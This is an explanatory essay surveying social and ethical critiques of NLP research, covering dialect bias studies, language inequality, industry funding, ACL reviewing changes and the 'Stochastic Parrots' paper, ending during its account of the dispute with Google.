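# Social and ethical critiques of natural language processing research, and what they ask of researchers

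## What is being criticised, and where did the criticism begin?

Natural language processing (NLP) is research on computer systems that analyse, translate, transcribe or produce human language. It is used in machine translation, speech recognition, search engines and chatbots. The field's main scholarly body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), runs its major conferences and keeps an online archive of papers, the ACL Anthology. Since about 2016, critics, many of them NLP researchers themselves, have argued that this work does social harm that researchers neither measure nor discuss enough. Their criticisms concern different stages of an ordinary study and include the pay of people who label data, dialects that software handles badly, electricity use, and the ownership of recordings of languages with few speakers.

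### How a study is made

In a typical project, a team might want a program that flags abusive posts on a social network. The team must first decide what the program should do, and since "abusive" has no natural definition, they must define it themselves. The social question at this stage is whether anyone should automate the task at all. In *The Only Way is Ethics*, Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) advise researchers to ask this before they start.

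Next the team gathers text, or recordings if it is a speech project. The text often comes from scraping, which means copying public posts in bulk. People did not write these posts for research, which raises the question of whether publishing a post amounts to consenting to this use.

A program of this kind learns from examples that people have marked as abusive or harmless. Many teams hire these annotators through crowdsourcing sites, where strangers do small tasks for small payments. Papers often don't say who did this work or on what terms. According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), Shmueli and colleagues found that 10% of accepted papers at three major NLP conferences used crowdsourcing, and that only 17% of those mentioned payment. The instructions given to annotators can also affect the labels. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues,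 2020) describes an experiment in which Sap and colleagues told some annotators about possible dialect differences before they labelled tweets. Those annotators were significantly less likely to mark tweets with features of African-American English as offensive.

The next step is training. A model is a large collection of numbers, and a training program repeatedly makes small changes to them until the model's answers agree more often with the labels. Most teams now start from a language model, a system that somebody else has already trained to predict text from surrounding text. The small language models of 2018 mainly served as parts of other systems. Their much larger successors answer questions, write software and work as agents. Training a large language model takes so much computing that it raises questions about the environmental effects of the electricity used and about who can afford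 to do such research.

The team tests the program on posts held back from training. When many teams use the same fixed set of test items and the same score, they have a benchmark, and beating the best earlier score is a standard way to claim progress. Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research*, stress that the score is only a proxy for ability. A model can do well by exploiting accidental regularities in the test data, and researchers may be tempted to fit their systems to a test set that stays in use for years. The social question is whose language the test contains, because an average score can hide poor results for one group. If nine tenths of the test posts come from speakers for whom the program is right 95% of the time, and one tenth from speakers for whom it is right 65% of the time, the paper will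 report an accuracy of 92%.

The last stage is peer review. Authors send the paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the central reviewing service for ACL's conferences. Three reviewers read it, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, summarises their verdicts in a meta-review. Some papers also get an ethics review under the *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*. The authors then commit the reviewed paper to a conference, whose programme chairs accept or reject it. Reiter (2026), in *What is the purpose of ACL conferences*, says the reviewing stage takes around three months.

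The question at this last stage is whose papers get reviewed, and it became pressing in 2026. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions, up from 10,518 in January, and 10,636 reviewers. Its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) responds by capping the number of papers reviewed. Each paper is now expected to supply a qualified reviewer or chair, and those that don't enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. This burdens newcomers most, although ARR lets a qualified outsider vouch for a paper and proposes to match beginners with mentors.

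### Why ethics seemed remote

In medicine, somebody outside the research team has to approve an experiment on people before it begins. The rule grew out of the Nuremberg trials and later scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. In the United States, institutional review boards (IRBs) weigh the risks to human subjects and decide whether to approve the research. NLP research rarely came before them, largely because of the definition of a human subject. Under the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information by intervening or interacting with the person, or obtains or uses identifiable private information. Information counts as private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing, or that it would not become public. Research on a newspaper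 archive meets neither condition and, on the usual reading, neither does research on public posts.

*Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (Metcalf and Crawford, 2016) suggests that habit reinforced the rule, because computer scientists saw themselves as working on systems and mathematics and used data about people only to test the systems. Metcalf and Crawford also reject the premise that public data can do no further harm. Their example is a 2016 study that tried to identify the pseudonymous street artist Banksy. Its researchers took a man whom a newspaper had already named, collected his and his wife's former addresses from electoral rolls, worked out where he had probably gone to school and played football, and compared all this with the locations of the artworks. They said they respected his privacy because they had used only public data. Each item revealed little by itself,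 but the combination could expose someone who had chosen to stay hidden.

In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) measured how often NLP researchers sought approval from ethics boards. They searched the ACL Anthology for phrases such as "ethics committee" and "consent form", then checked the results by hand. Researchers had sought approval for fewer than 0.8% of papers since 2006, and fewer than 1.3% since 2016. In the 58 conference and journal papers that the study examined closely, researchers had sought approval for collecting data in 24 and for annotation in 20, but for reusing existing data in only one and for a complete system in only one.

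Such figures are better evidence of a gap in oversight than of negligence. Some authors may have obtained approval without mentioning it (though Santy and colleagues doubt that many did), and much NLP work does not legally require approval. The gap is that boards reviewed researchers' direct dealings with people, but hardly ever what researchers then built from those people's words.

### Hovy and Spruit's paper of 2016

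Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, argued that this arrangement no longer suited the field. NLP had developed using newswire and novels, published text with a loose or distant connection to its author. By 2016 much of the data came from social media, where the authors are living people whom the results can affect. Language also reveals a great deal about its speaker, sometimes without the speaker's knowledge. Hovy and Spruit pointed to the outcry over a 2014 experiment in which Facebook altered what users saw to test whether moods spread. Yet their search of the ACL Anthology for words beginning with "ethic" found three papers, one of them a book review and another a panel discussion.

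The paper is short and not hostile to its field. Hovy and Spruit thought the public either dismissed AI or exaggerated its dangers, which was partly why they wanted practitioners to lead the discussion. They set privacy aside because it concerns all the data sciences, and sorted the remaining problems by source.

*Exclusion* comes from the data. Every collection of text over-represents some group, and a model trained on it processes all writing as if it came from that group. Hovy and Spruit cite two 2015 studies in which leading systems were significantly less accurate on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. They suggest simple fixes, such as removing some of the over-represented group's text from the training data.

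*Overgeneralisation* comes from the model, which gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Their example is software that infers personal traits from text. Someone who turns thirty and is congratulated on retiring may be amused, but the same technique, trained with different labels, can guess at religion or sexual orientation, where the same error rate seems intolerable. They propose that designers ask "would a false answer be worse than no answer?" and let a system abstain when its confidence is low.

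*Exposure* comes from the choice of research topics. Underexposure means neglect. For example, in a sample of Twitter posts from 2013, 11 of the 31 most frequent languages had no treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up that was then a basic resource for building tools. Overexposure means damaging attention. Hovy and Spruit suggest that if studies repeatedly found one group's language hard to process, people might come to regard the group as difficult or abnormal.

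*Dual use* means that other people can use research results for good or harm. Statistical analysis of writing style can help establish the origin of a historical text, but it can also reveal the identity of an anonymous political dissident.

The evidence behind these categories is uneven. Measured differences in accuracy support the claim of exclusion, and a count of resources supports the claim of underexposure. The worry about overexposure is inferred from the psychological finding that people judge whatever they can easily recall to be more important, and Hovy and Spruit cite no case of NLP research having had this effect. On dual use, they show that the techniques could be used for good or harm, but not that anyone had used them that way. They were also not quite alone, as University of Washington's *Societal Impact of NLP*, a set of teaching slides, credits them with raising awareness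 in English-language NLP circles and lists a 2016 work by Lefeuvre-Halftermeyer and colleagues beside theirs.

### Two kinds of harm

To describe how these systems harm people, many later writers adopted a distinction that Blodgett and colleagues credit to Barocas and colleagues and to Crawford, both in 2017. An *allocational harm* arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly between social groups, as when a program that screens job applications passes over qualified candidates from one group. A *representational harm* arises when a system demeans a group, shows it in a less favourable light than others, or fails to recognise that it exists. In a well-known case, translation software translated "she is a doctor" and "he is a nurse" into a language without gendered pronouns and back again, and returned "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". The output repeated a stereotype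 about who does which work, although it did not deny anyone a job.

Some problems don't fit neatly into either allocational or representational harm. A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with one accent denies people with that accent a service that works, which could count as allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues classify unequal performance as representational harm, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats quality of service as a third dimension.

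How the two harms are connected matters more than what they are called. The 2026 survey describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias. Blodgett and colleagues are more cautious about that link. Of the 146 papers on "bias" in NLP that they read, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation and only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Authors would find a stereotype in a model and speculate about its effect on how résumés are sorted, without measuring that effect. The caution seems right. A stereotype in a model may well lead to a lost job, but researchers have to show how. Blodgett and colleagues add that a demeaning representation is wrong in itself, and so worth studying even if nobody loses a job because of it.

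### Three claims that often run together

Much of the criticism combines three claims, and writers slide easily from one to another. The abusive-post project can keep them apart.

Suppose the finished program flags harmless posts in African-American English more often than other harmless posts. If a social network adopts it and deletes what it flags, speakers of African-American English lose part of their audience. The criticism here is that *research causes harm*. This causal claim needs evidence that somebody used the system and that people were worse off as a result.

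Suppose also that the team defined "abusive" without asking any of those speakers. Anyone who objects to that is claiming that *research reflects unequal power*, and the objection could hold even if nobody ever used the program. The evidence for it is who paid, who picked the task, and whose language came first. Hovy and Spruit gave an early version when they observed that English opens the biggest market for language tools, and that the existing English tools then make it the easiest language for trying new ideas.

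A critic may conclude from either complaint that *researchers must work differently*, for instance by consulting the speakers before writing the labelling instructions. To support this claim about duty, the critic has to explain why the duty falls on researchers and not on the company that runs the network, and give some reason to expect that consultation would change the outcome.

People can accept one of these claims and resist the others. Hovy and Spruit thought dual-use problems were real but "hardly addressable on the level of the individual researcher", and looked to the community as a whole to address them. Blodgett and colleagues endorse all three claims. They say that NLP systems can harm people and that language helps maintain social hierarchies, and they ask researchers to rethink the power relations between technologists and the communities their systems affect.

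### From 2017 to 2026

- April 2017: ACL holds its first workshop on ethics in NLP, in Valencia, with Hovy and Spruit among the organisers. The proceedings, ACL's *Ethics in Natural Language Processing* (2017), contain thirteen papers, on subjects from clinical text to dialect bias in YouTube's captions.
- 2018: Emily Bender and Batya Friedman propose data statements.
- 2019: Emma Strubell and colleagues publish estimates of the energy that NLP models consume.
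- 2020: ACL adopts a Code of Ethics, as Nissim, Patti and Savoldi (2025), in *Practising responsibility*, recount. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, begins to require statements of broader impact. Steven Bird publishes "Decolonising Speech and Language Technology".
- 2021: Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". ACL's conferences introduce impact statements of their own. The first ARR deadline falls in May, according to ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences*.
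- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2024: ACL drops the anonymity period that had restricted preprints during review. Pranav, Storks and Lauscher (2026), in *The Double Bind*, later examine how this bears on authors at institutions of different standing.
- October 2026: ARR's cap on reviewed papers takes effect, and ACL Rolling Review brings in a new form of the Responsible NLP Checklist, the questions on ethics, impact and reproducibility that authors answer when they submit.

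## What does it mean to say that language technology serves the powerful?

Critics who say that language technology serves the powerful may mean that researchers choose their aims without asking who could be hurt, that systems work better for people whose languages and dialects are already associated with wealth or prestige, or that companies decide what gets studied. The criticism can be true even if nobody intended the result. Researchers have looked for evidence on all three claims, mostly by counting things in published papers or by giving a system two versions of the same text. This evidence is considerably better at showing what happens than at explaining the causes.

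### What researchers say their work is for

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" by researchers who had set out to find harms. They searched the ACL Anthology for "bias" and "fairness" up to May 2020, followed citations in both directions, and kept only work on written text. They then compared each paper's stated reason for the work with the technique it proposed. The reason was vague or missing in 16% of the papers. In 32%, the researchers expressed no apparent ethical concern and often treated bias as a problem of system performance.

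Researchers also used the word "bias" for quite different problems. They spoke of racial bias when a model's internal representations placed African American names close to unpleasant words, and when a toxicity detector scored tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns text about people and the second concerns text by them, so a fix for one may do nothing for the other. Adjusting how a model represents names won't help someone whose posts keep getting removed.

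Blodgett and colleagues think these papers lacked an account of how language relates to social rank. Sociolinguists study people's beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct or educated, and these beliefs easily become beliefs about the speakers. A program that treats a dialect as faulty English then reproduces an old justification for treating its speakers as less capable. This interpretation comes from other disciplines, and counting papers cannot test it. The count does show that researchers who measured bias often failed to explain why what they measured was a problem. A measurement can be sound even if the paper's introduction is vague, but the vagueness makes it hard to tell whether a proposed remedy has worked.

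In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) examined which values researchers in a neighbouring field express in their papers. They took the 100 most cited papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for the years 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each sentence by sentence. They recorded every property of research that a sentence presented as desirable, and found 59 such values. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Autonomy and justice appeared in none. Most of the papers (68%) mentioned no social need for the work, and 4% made a rigorous case that the work met one. Only two mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed it.

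Deciding which value a sentence expresses takes judgement. Pairs of readers agreed 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance. Papers that don't mention harm are much easier to count, and that count is hard to dispute. However, it covers only papers written before NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020.

Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its values in ways that centralise power. Average accuracy gives little weight to small groups, and large datasets favour whoever can afford to collect and process them. Researchers praise efficiency mainly because it lets them train larger models on the same machines, and only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency valued using few resources. Each step is plausible, but a paper's effects can't be inferred from the values it names. A faster training method also helps a small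 university lab once it is public, whatever its inventors wrote about scale. Somebody would have to study how the method is used to learn who benefited.

### Which languages get working tools

It is easier to measure how well language technology serves different languages. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two unnamed official languages with roughly similar numbers of native speakers, 29 million and 18 million. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and appeared in 69 datasets in two large catalogues, while the second had 5,500 articles and appeared in two datasets.

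To see how common such gaps were, the team sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. They used Wikipedia pages to measure raw text and the two catalogues to measure labelled data.

| Class | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (almost no data) | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
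| 3 | Indonesian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 (most data) | English, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 5 consists of seven languages. Class 0 contains most of the languages but only about 15% of the speakers, so the neglect looks nearly total when measured by languages but much less so when measured by speakers.

Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, built a measure that can give equal weight to every speaker or to every language. Each language has a utility *u*, which is the performance of its best published system divided by the best possible performance or, where that is unknown, by the best achieved in any language. Each language also has a weight *d* that represents demand. For a language with *n* speakers, *d* = *n*^τ / Σ*n*^τ, where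 the sum runs over all languages and the exponent τ lies between 0 and 1. The global score is the weighted sum *M* = Σ(*d* × *u*). Setting τ to 1 weights speakers equally, and setting it to 0 weights languages equally.

Suppose the world had only two languages, one with 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, the other with 10 million speakers and a utility of 0.3. Weighting the languages by their number of speakers gives an average utility of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and weighting them equally gives 0.60. A compromise exponent of τ = 0.5 gives 0.75. The choice of exponent also affects which languages researchers should work on next. Weighting by speakers favours more work on Mandarin and Hindi, while weighting languages equally favours North Sami and Warlpiri. Researchers cannot choose between these priorities by calculation.

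Blasi and colleagues applied the measure to six tasks. Speech synthesis had the widest coverage, with published results for more than 630 languages, but for most of them the quality was about half that of the English system. The standard tests of question answering covered 17 languages. The team also found that the estimated economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of NLP papers about it with substantially less error than the number of speakers did.

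That last result is the closest this literature comes to direct evidence for the charge, but it has limits. Languages with wealthier speakers also tend to have more speakers, so the influences of wealth and population are hard to separate. The paper calls its investigation preliminary and does not claim to have found the cause. Its count of papers at international conferences also misses commercial products and much local research, such as the 396 papers published at the Japanese NLP society's own conference in 2020.

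Supply and demand could produce this pattern without anyone intending it. Training requires text, some societies put far more of it online than others, and companies build first for customers who can pay. The finding about economic output fits this explanation well. It also fits what many critics mean, because a market that responds to purchasing power serves the people who have it. The explanation therefore answers the charge of ill will but not the charge of unequal service. The remaining dispute is whether researchers should follow the market. At present they have little professional reason to do otherwise, since Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages are not cited more often.

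The supply of data also depends partly on people's efforts. For one of the six tasks, producing the inflected forms of words (such as "runs" from "run"), coverage had improved steadily to about 140 languages. A small, carefully made dataset is enough for that task, and the UniMorph project brought together people around the world who could make one. Translation and speech synthesis need far more data and computing power, so goodwill and expertise achieve less.

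Both studies describe the period before multilingual chatbots. Joshi and colleagues expected that training on raw text would help languages with some presence on the web and leave class 0 languages further behind, because they have almost no text to train on. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026), which cites both studies, states its criticism in its title. The figures from 2020 and 2021 show that the gap was very large then, but not how large it is now.

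### African American English, from toxicity filters to chatbots

Unequal treatment also occurs within one language. More than 30 million people speak African American English, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026). The dialect has its own consistent rules. For example, "be" in "he be working" marks a habit.

The early findings concerned single-purpose tools. In 2019 two teams, led by Maarten Sap and Thomas Davidson, found that toxicity detectors scored tweets with features of African American English as more offensive than tweets without them. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues documented racial disparities in speech recognition. Careless labels or a shortage of examples could explain such results, and better data might then fix them. Large language models raised the further possibility that a system might process the dialect well and still produce worse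 judgements about the people who use it.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting the "matched guise" method from sociolinguistics. In the original method, people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. The researchers replaced the listeners with 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the recordings with tweets. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real". They also used unpaired tweets in the two dialects, because in real life topics vary with dialect too.

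The team put each tweet into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. If "lazy" became more probable after the African American English version of a tweet than after its translation, only the dialect could explain the difference.

The adjectives came from a series of studies, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose words to describe ethnic groups. The models' associations with African American English were closest to the answers people gave in the 1930s, and were even more negative. When Hofmann and colleagues asked explicitly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave favourable adjectives. They call the associations with the dialect covert and those with the named group overt.

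When the researchers then gave the models decisions to make, the models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial for an unspecified crime, where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with artificial errors, and found that a general reaction to dialects, or to any departure from the standard, could not fully explain the results.

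Larger models were better at processing African American English but had stronger negative associations with its speakers. Training with human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model towards preferred answers, did not help much either. When the team compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, the overt associations had become more favourable but the covert ones had not changed significantly, so the gap between them had widened. This improvement in overt associations could easily mislead a developer who tests only for open racism.

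Scarce data may not fully explain these results. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Such scarcity could well explain why models write the dialect badly. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, a Llama model used the habitual "be" only 14% as often as people do. But scarcity does not readily explain why models that are better at processing the dialect judge its speakers more harshly. Hofmann and colleagues suspect that models absorb attitudes from web text, including parodies of the dialect, while developers filter out only the overt racism. Like scarcity, this explanation does not require ill intent, but it suggests that adding more text of the same kind would be a poor remedy.

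Later tests show that the pattern extends beyond GPT-4. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 gave texts in African American English lower ratings for professional tone, how educated the writer seemed, and hireability, and the difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14. The ratings for professional tone could be defended as merely reporting a convention that many employers hold, but that defence works less well for hireability. Employers usually compare applicants, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that comparison makes the bias worse.

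*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports less uniform results. The researchers had a language model translate 17,479 tweets into Standard American English and back, and asked three native speakers to check a sample of 2,000. They then tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download. To separate the effect of dialect from translation errors, they looked at tweets that a model labeled with the same sentiment in the original and back-translated versions. Even among these, 13% to 48% of tweets, depending on the model, got a different label in Standard American English.

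The models also had to choose between two continuations of a text in African American English, one in that dialect and one in the standard dialect. Microsoft's Phi-4 chose the standard one 59.9% of the time. Google's Gemma-3 was an exception, choosing the matching dialect 63.4% of the time, though only 42.9% of the time on a separate test sample. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger systems have appeared since, so the exact rates matter less than the general preference for the standard dialect.

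The same paper shows that developers can reduce the bias without retraining the model. It compared a model's internal activity on paired texts, worked out the average difference between the dialects, and added a small amount of that difference while the model was running. This "steering" raised the rate at which the models chose the matching dialect by 18 to 24 percentage points, but they still often chose the standard version.

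The problem extends beyond race in the United States. Mainz University's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* describes a similar bias. It was stronger in larger models and persisted when researchers compared the dialect texts with artificially misspelt standard German.

The experiments show that many models judge people differently because of dialect alone, but not how many people have been harmed as a result. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the details of their tasks, and no court would decide a murder case from a single tweet. They say that the prejudice "might already be affecting AI decisions", for example where employers use language models to screen applicants. That is a reasonable inference, and better supported than the older speculation that stereotypes in a model would somehow affect the sorting of résumés, because the researchers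 tested the models' judgements directly. Confirming it would require records of real decisions.

### Company money and company models

Critics also point to the companies that pay for the research. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 NLP papers for authors employed by the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange. The share of papers with at least one such author rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2022. These figures are probably underestimates, since the list left out private firms such as OpenAI.

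An author's stated employer shows only part of their connection to industry, so the team also looked up the CVs of 681 people who had published at ACL's 2022 conference. Among faculty members with information online, 66% had received industry funding, with 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. Among students, 74% had won a company scholarship or done an internship. Many authors gave no such information, and those who did may not be typical.

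Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, examined dependence more directly. They drew 100 papers at random from EMNLP 2022, another of the main NLP conferences, and recorded who had made the models and datasets each paper used and who held the scores it tried to beat. Of the 100 papers, 87 used a pre-trained model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. Most of the cited works from 2022 in every category had a company author, compared with only 13.3% of all NLP papers that year. Aitken and colleagues conclude that companies' work is cited at least three times as often as one would expect.

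That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 13.3% comes from the earlier study by Abdalla and colleagues, which counted only the largest technology companies and covered every venue in the ACL Anthology. Aitken and colleagues counted any for-profit employer and found a company author on 44% of the papers in their sample. Companies still supplied more than their share of what other researchers build on, but the excess is smaller when measured against 44%.

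The case for the companies is also strong. Training a large model costs more than most universities can spend. Yet 43 of the 50 purely academic papers in the sample used a pretrained model, so much of this work depended on companies sharing what they had built. Abdalla and colleagues credit large companies with funding conferences and contributing to important advances. Aitken and colleagues concede that recent progress might have been impossible without the companies.

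However, companies don't always choose to be open. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3, and outsiders waited almost a year for general access, which still excluded some functions. In the EMNLP sample, 94% of academic papers came with public code, compared with 75% of papers with a company author. A field that relies on companies to release models has little say over which models it gets or which languages and dialects they handle well.

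Aitken and colleagues state that their figures do not prove "corporate capture", in which an industry uses its influence to steer research. Proof would require showing that NLP researchers would have asked different questions or discussed their results differently without that influence. Aitken and colleagues suggest comparing periods or subfields in which companies were heavily involved with others in which they were not.

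## What did "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argue, and what has held up?

The best-known criticism of language models appeared in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could be too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru had until recently co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, another of the four authors. The four were reacting to a race to build larger models. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Switch-C, another Google model, had 1.57 trillion, about 4,600 times as many, and the training text had grown from 16 to 745 gigabytes.

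"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that strings pieces of language together based on how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase soon became more famous than the paper. In the 2023 word-of-the-year vote described in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, it beat "ChatGPT" and "hallucination" in a special category for AI. Many people therefore know the paper only for the claim that language models understand nothing, although much of it is about where training text comes from and what researchers spend their time on. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, rejects the parrot claim but thinks the paper should have been at least two papers, one of which raised many valid ethical concerns. The arguments need to be assessed separately because some have held up much better than others.

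### Text from the web

Bender and colleagues argue that a dataset can contain much of the web without containing everyone's point of view. They describe how people drop out at each stage between having something to say and appearing in a model's training text.

Internet users are disproportionately young and live in richer countries. Developers narrow the range of people further when they choose which sites to copy. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors have found that only 8.8% to 15% are women or girls. Harassment drives other people away. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. If people leave and set up their own sites,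 the training data may still omit them, because a program that collects pages by following links is less likely to find a blog that few others link to. The paper gives the example of a community of older people who blog about age discrimination.

Filtering removes more text. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a cleaned copy of part of the web, left out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words. Most of these words are about sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list includes "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, so the filter discarded harmless pages by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography. Bender and colleagues could only infer this loss, but later in 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the discarded text and found that the filter had disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups.

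There is good evidence about whose writing is scarce in the training text. Bender and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion, that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up a larger share of English training text than of the general population's opinions. To establish this, researchers would have to measure the views themselves, not just the age and sex of Reddit users.

A dataset also stops at the date it was collected. Social movements often work by changing how people talk, and a model trained on older text keeps the older way of talking. Bender and colleagues call this risk *value-lock*. In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia editors wrote articles about shootings of Black people more quickly and created or updated articles about earlier cases. A model trained before then would have learned from a record in which many of those events were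 missing or unconnected. Retraining would help only with movements that leave a written record, and news organisations tend to cover violent protests and ignore peaceful ones. Bender and colleagues also expected that even large companies could not afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

Bender and colleagues think testing a finished model for such problems is valuable, but they give three reasons why it can't show that the model is safe. First, the automatic tools that score text for toxicity make mistakes, and one widely used tool gave higher scores to sentences that merely mentioned marginalised groups. Second, auditors must know in advance which groups to check, and most started from categories in American law. Third, there may be no neutral standard. Men and women, for example, differ significantly in what they judge to be sexual harassment online, so a program that detects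 it can't match everyone's judgement.

These problems would be easier to address if researchers knew what was in the training text. Bender and colleagues warn of *documentation debt*, in which a dataset is undocumented and has grown too large for anyone to document afterwards. As with financial debt, a team saves effort now but leaves more for later, though in this case the later work may never be possible. They propose budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset and collecting only as much text as that budget can cover. This proposal, the most radical in the paper, would have ruled out most of the large models of 2021.

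### Benchmarks and fluent text

Bender and colleagues also thought that NLP researchers were working on the wrong thing. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three major conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well BERT and its successors did on benchmarks meant to test language understanding. If the models were passing these tests without understanding language, the work brought nobody closer to machines that understand it, and researchers could have put the effort into smaller, carefully chosen datasets in more languages.

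There was some evidence that models were doing this. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes an experiment in which BERT did surprisingly well at recognising the reasoning behind an argument. When Niven and Kao added negated versions of the test items, so that certain words no longer predicted the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance.

Other evidence was weaker. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to how Bender and colleagues used another study, in which researchers filtered a test set with the help of weak models. Bender and colleagues described this filtering as careful removal of misleading cues and concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place". Bowman replies that such filtering can distort scores by any amount, so a low score on the remaining items reveals little about a model's ability.

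"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that people read a language model's output as if a person had written it. Out of habit, readers form an idea of who the writer was, what the writer wanted and what the writer assumed they already knew. They therefore give fluent output the trust they would normally give a writer, although nobody has vouched for it.

Bender and colleagues list several ways this could cause harm. Readers might absorb stereotypes from generated text, or publish it so that later models learn from it. Extremists could fill a recruitment forum with invented supporters, since McGuffie and Newhouse had shown that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Fluent translation can also hide errors. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.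 The case shows how much damage misplaced trust can do, but the error was in a two-word phrase and did not depend on a very large language model. Models can also reproduce personal details from their training text, and the paper cites evidence that larger models are easier to exploit in this way.

### What the paper asked researchers to do

Bender and colleagues mostly recommend steps for researchers to take before they build anything. Researchers should first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and budget for choosing and documenting data. They should also hold a *pre-mortem*, a business exercise in which team members imagine that the project has failed and work backwards to possible causes. Bender and colleagues thought this would draw attention to the worst a system might do, whereas benchmarks measure only its average performance.

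"Stochastic Parrots" also recommends *value sensitive design*, a family of methods for finding out who will use a technology and who else it will affect, asking both groups what matters to them, and designing accordingly. For the abusive-post filter described earlier, the second group would include people whose posts it deletes. This has to happen early, because researchers are less willing to change a plan once they have committed to it.

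"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recognizes that large language models may have beneficial uses and doesn't call for a ban. For example, better language models could improve speech recognition and so provide better captions for Deaf people. If this requires large models, the paper suggests that researchers look for ways to keep that use while limiting others, perhaps by marking generated text so that people can detect it. It calls work on systems designed to imitate people a "bright line" and says developers should understand the effects of such systems before building them.

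### The dispute with Google

The paper caused a public row before most people could read it. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, set conditions for agreeing, and wrote that she would work out a date to leave if Google refused them. In early December she announced that Google had fired her.

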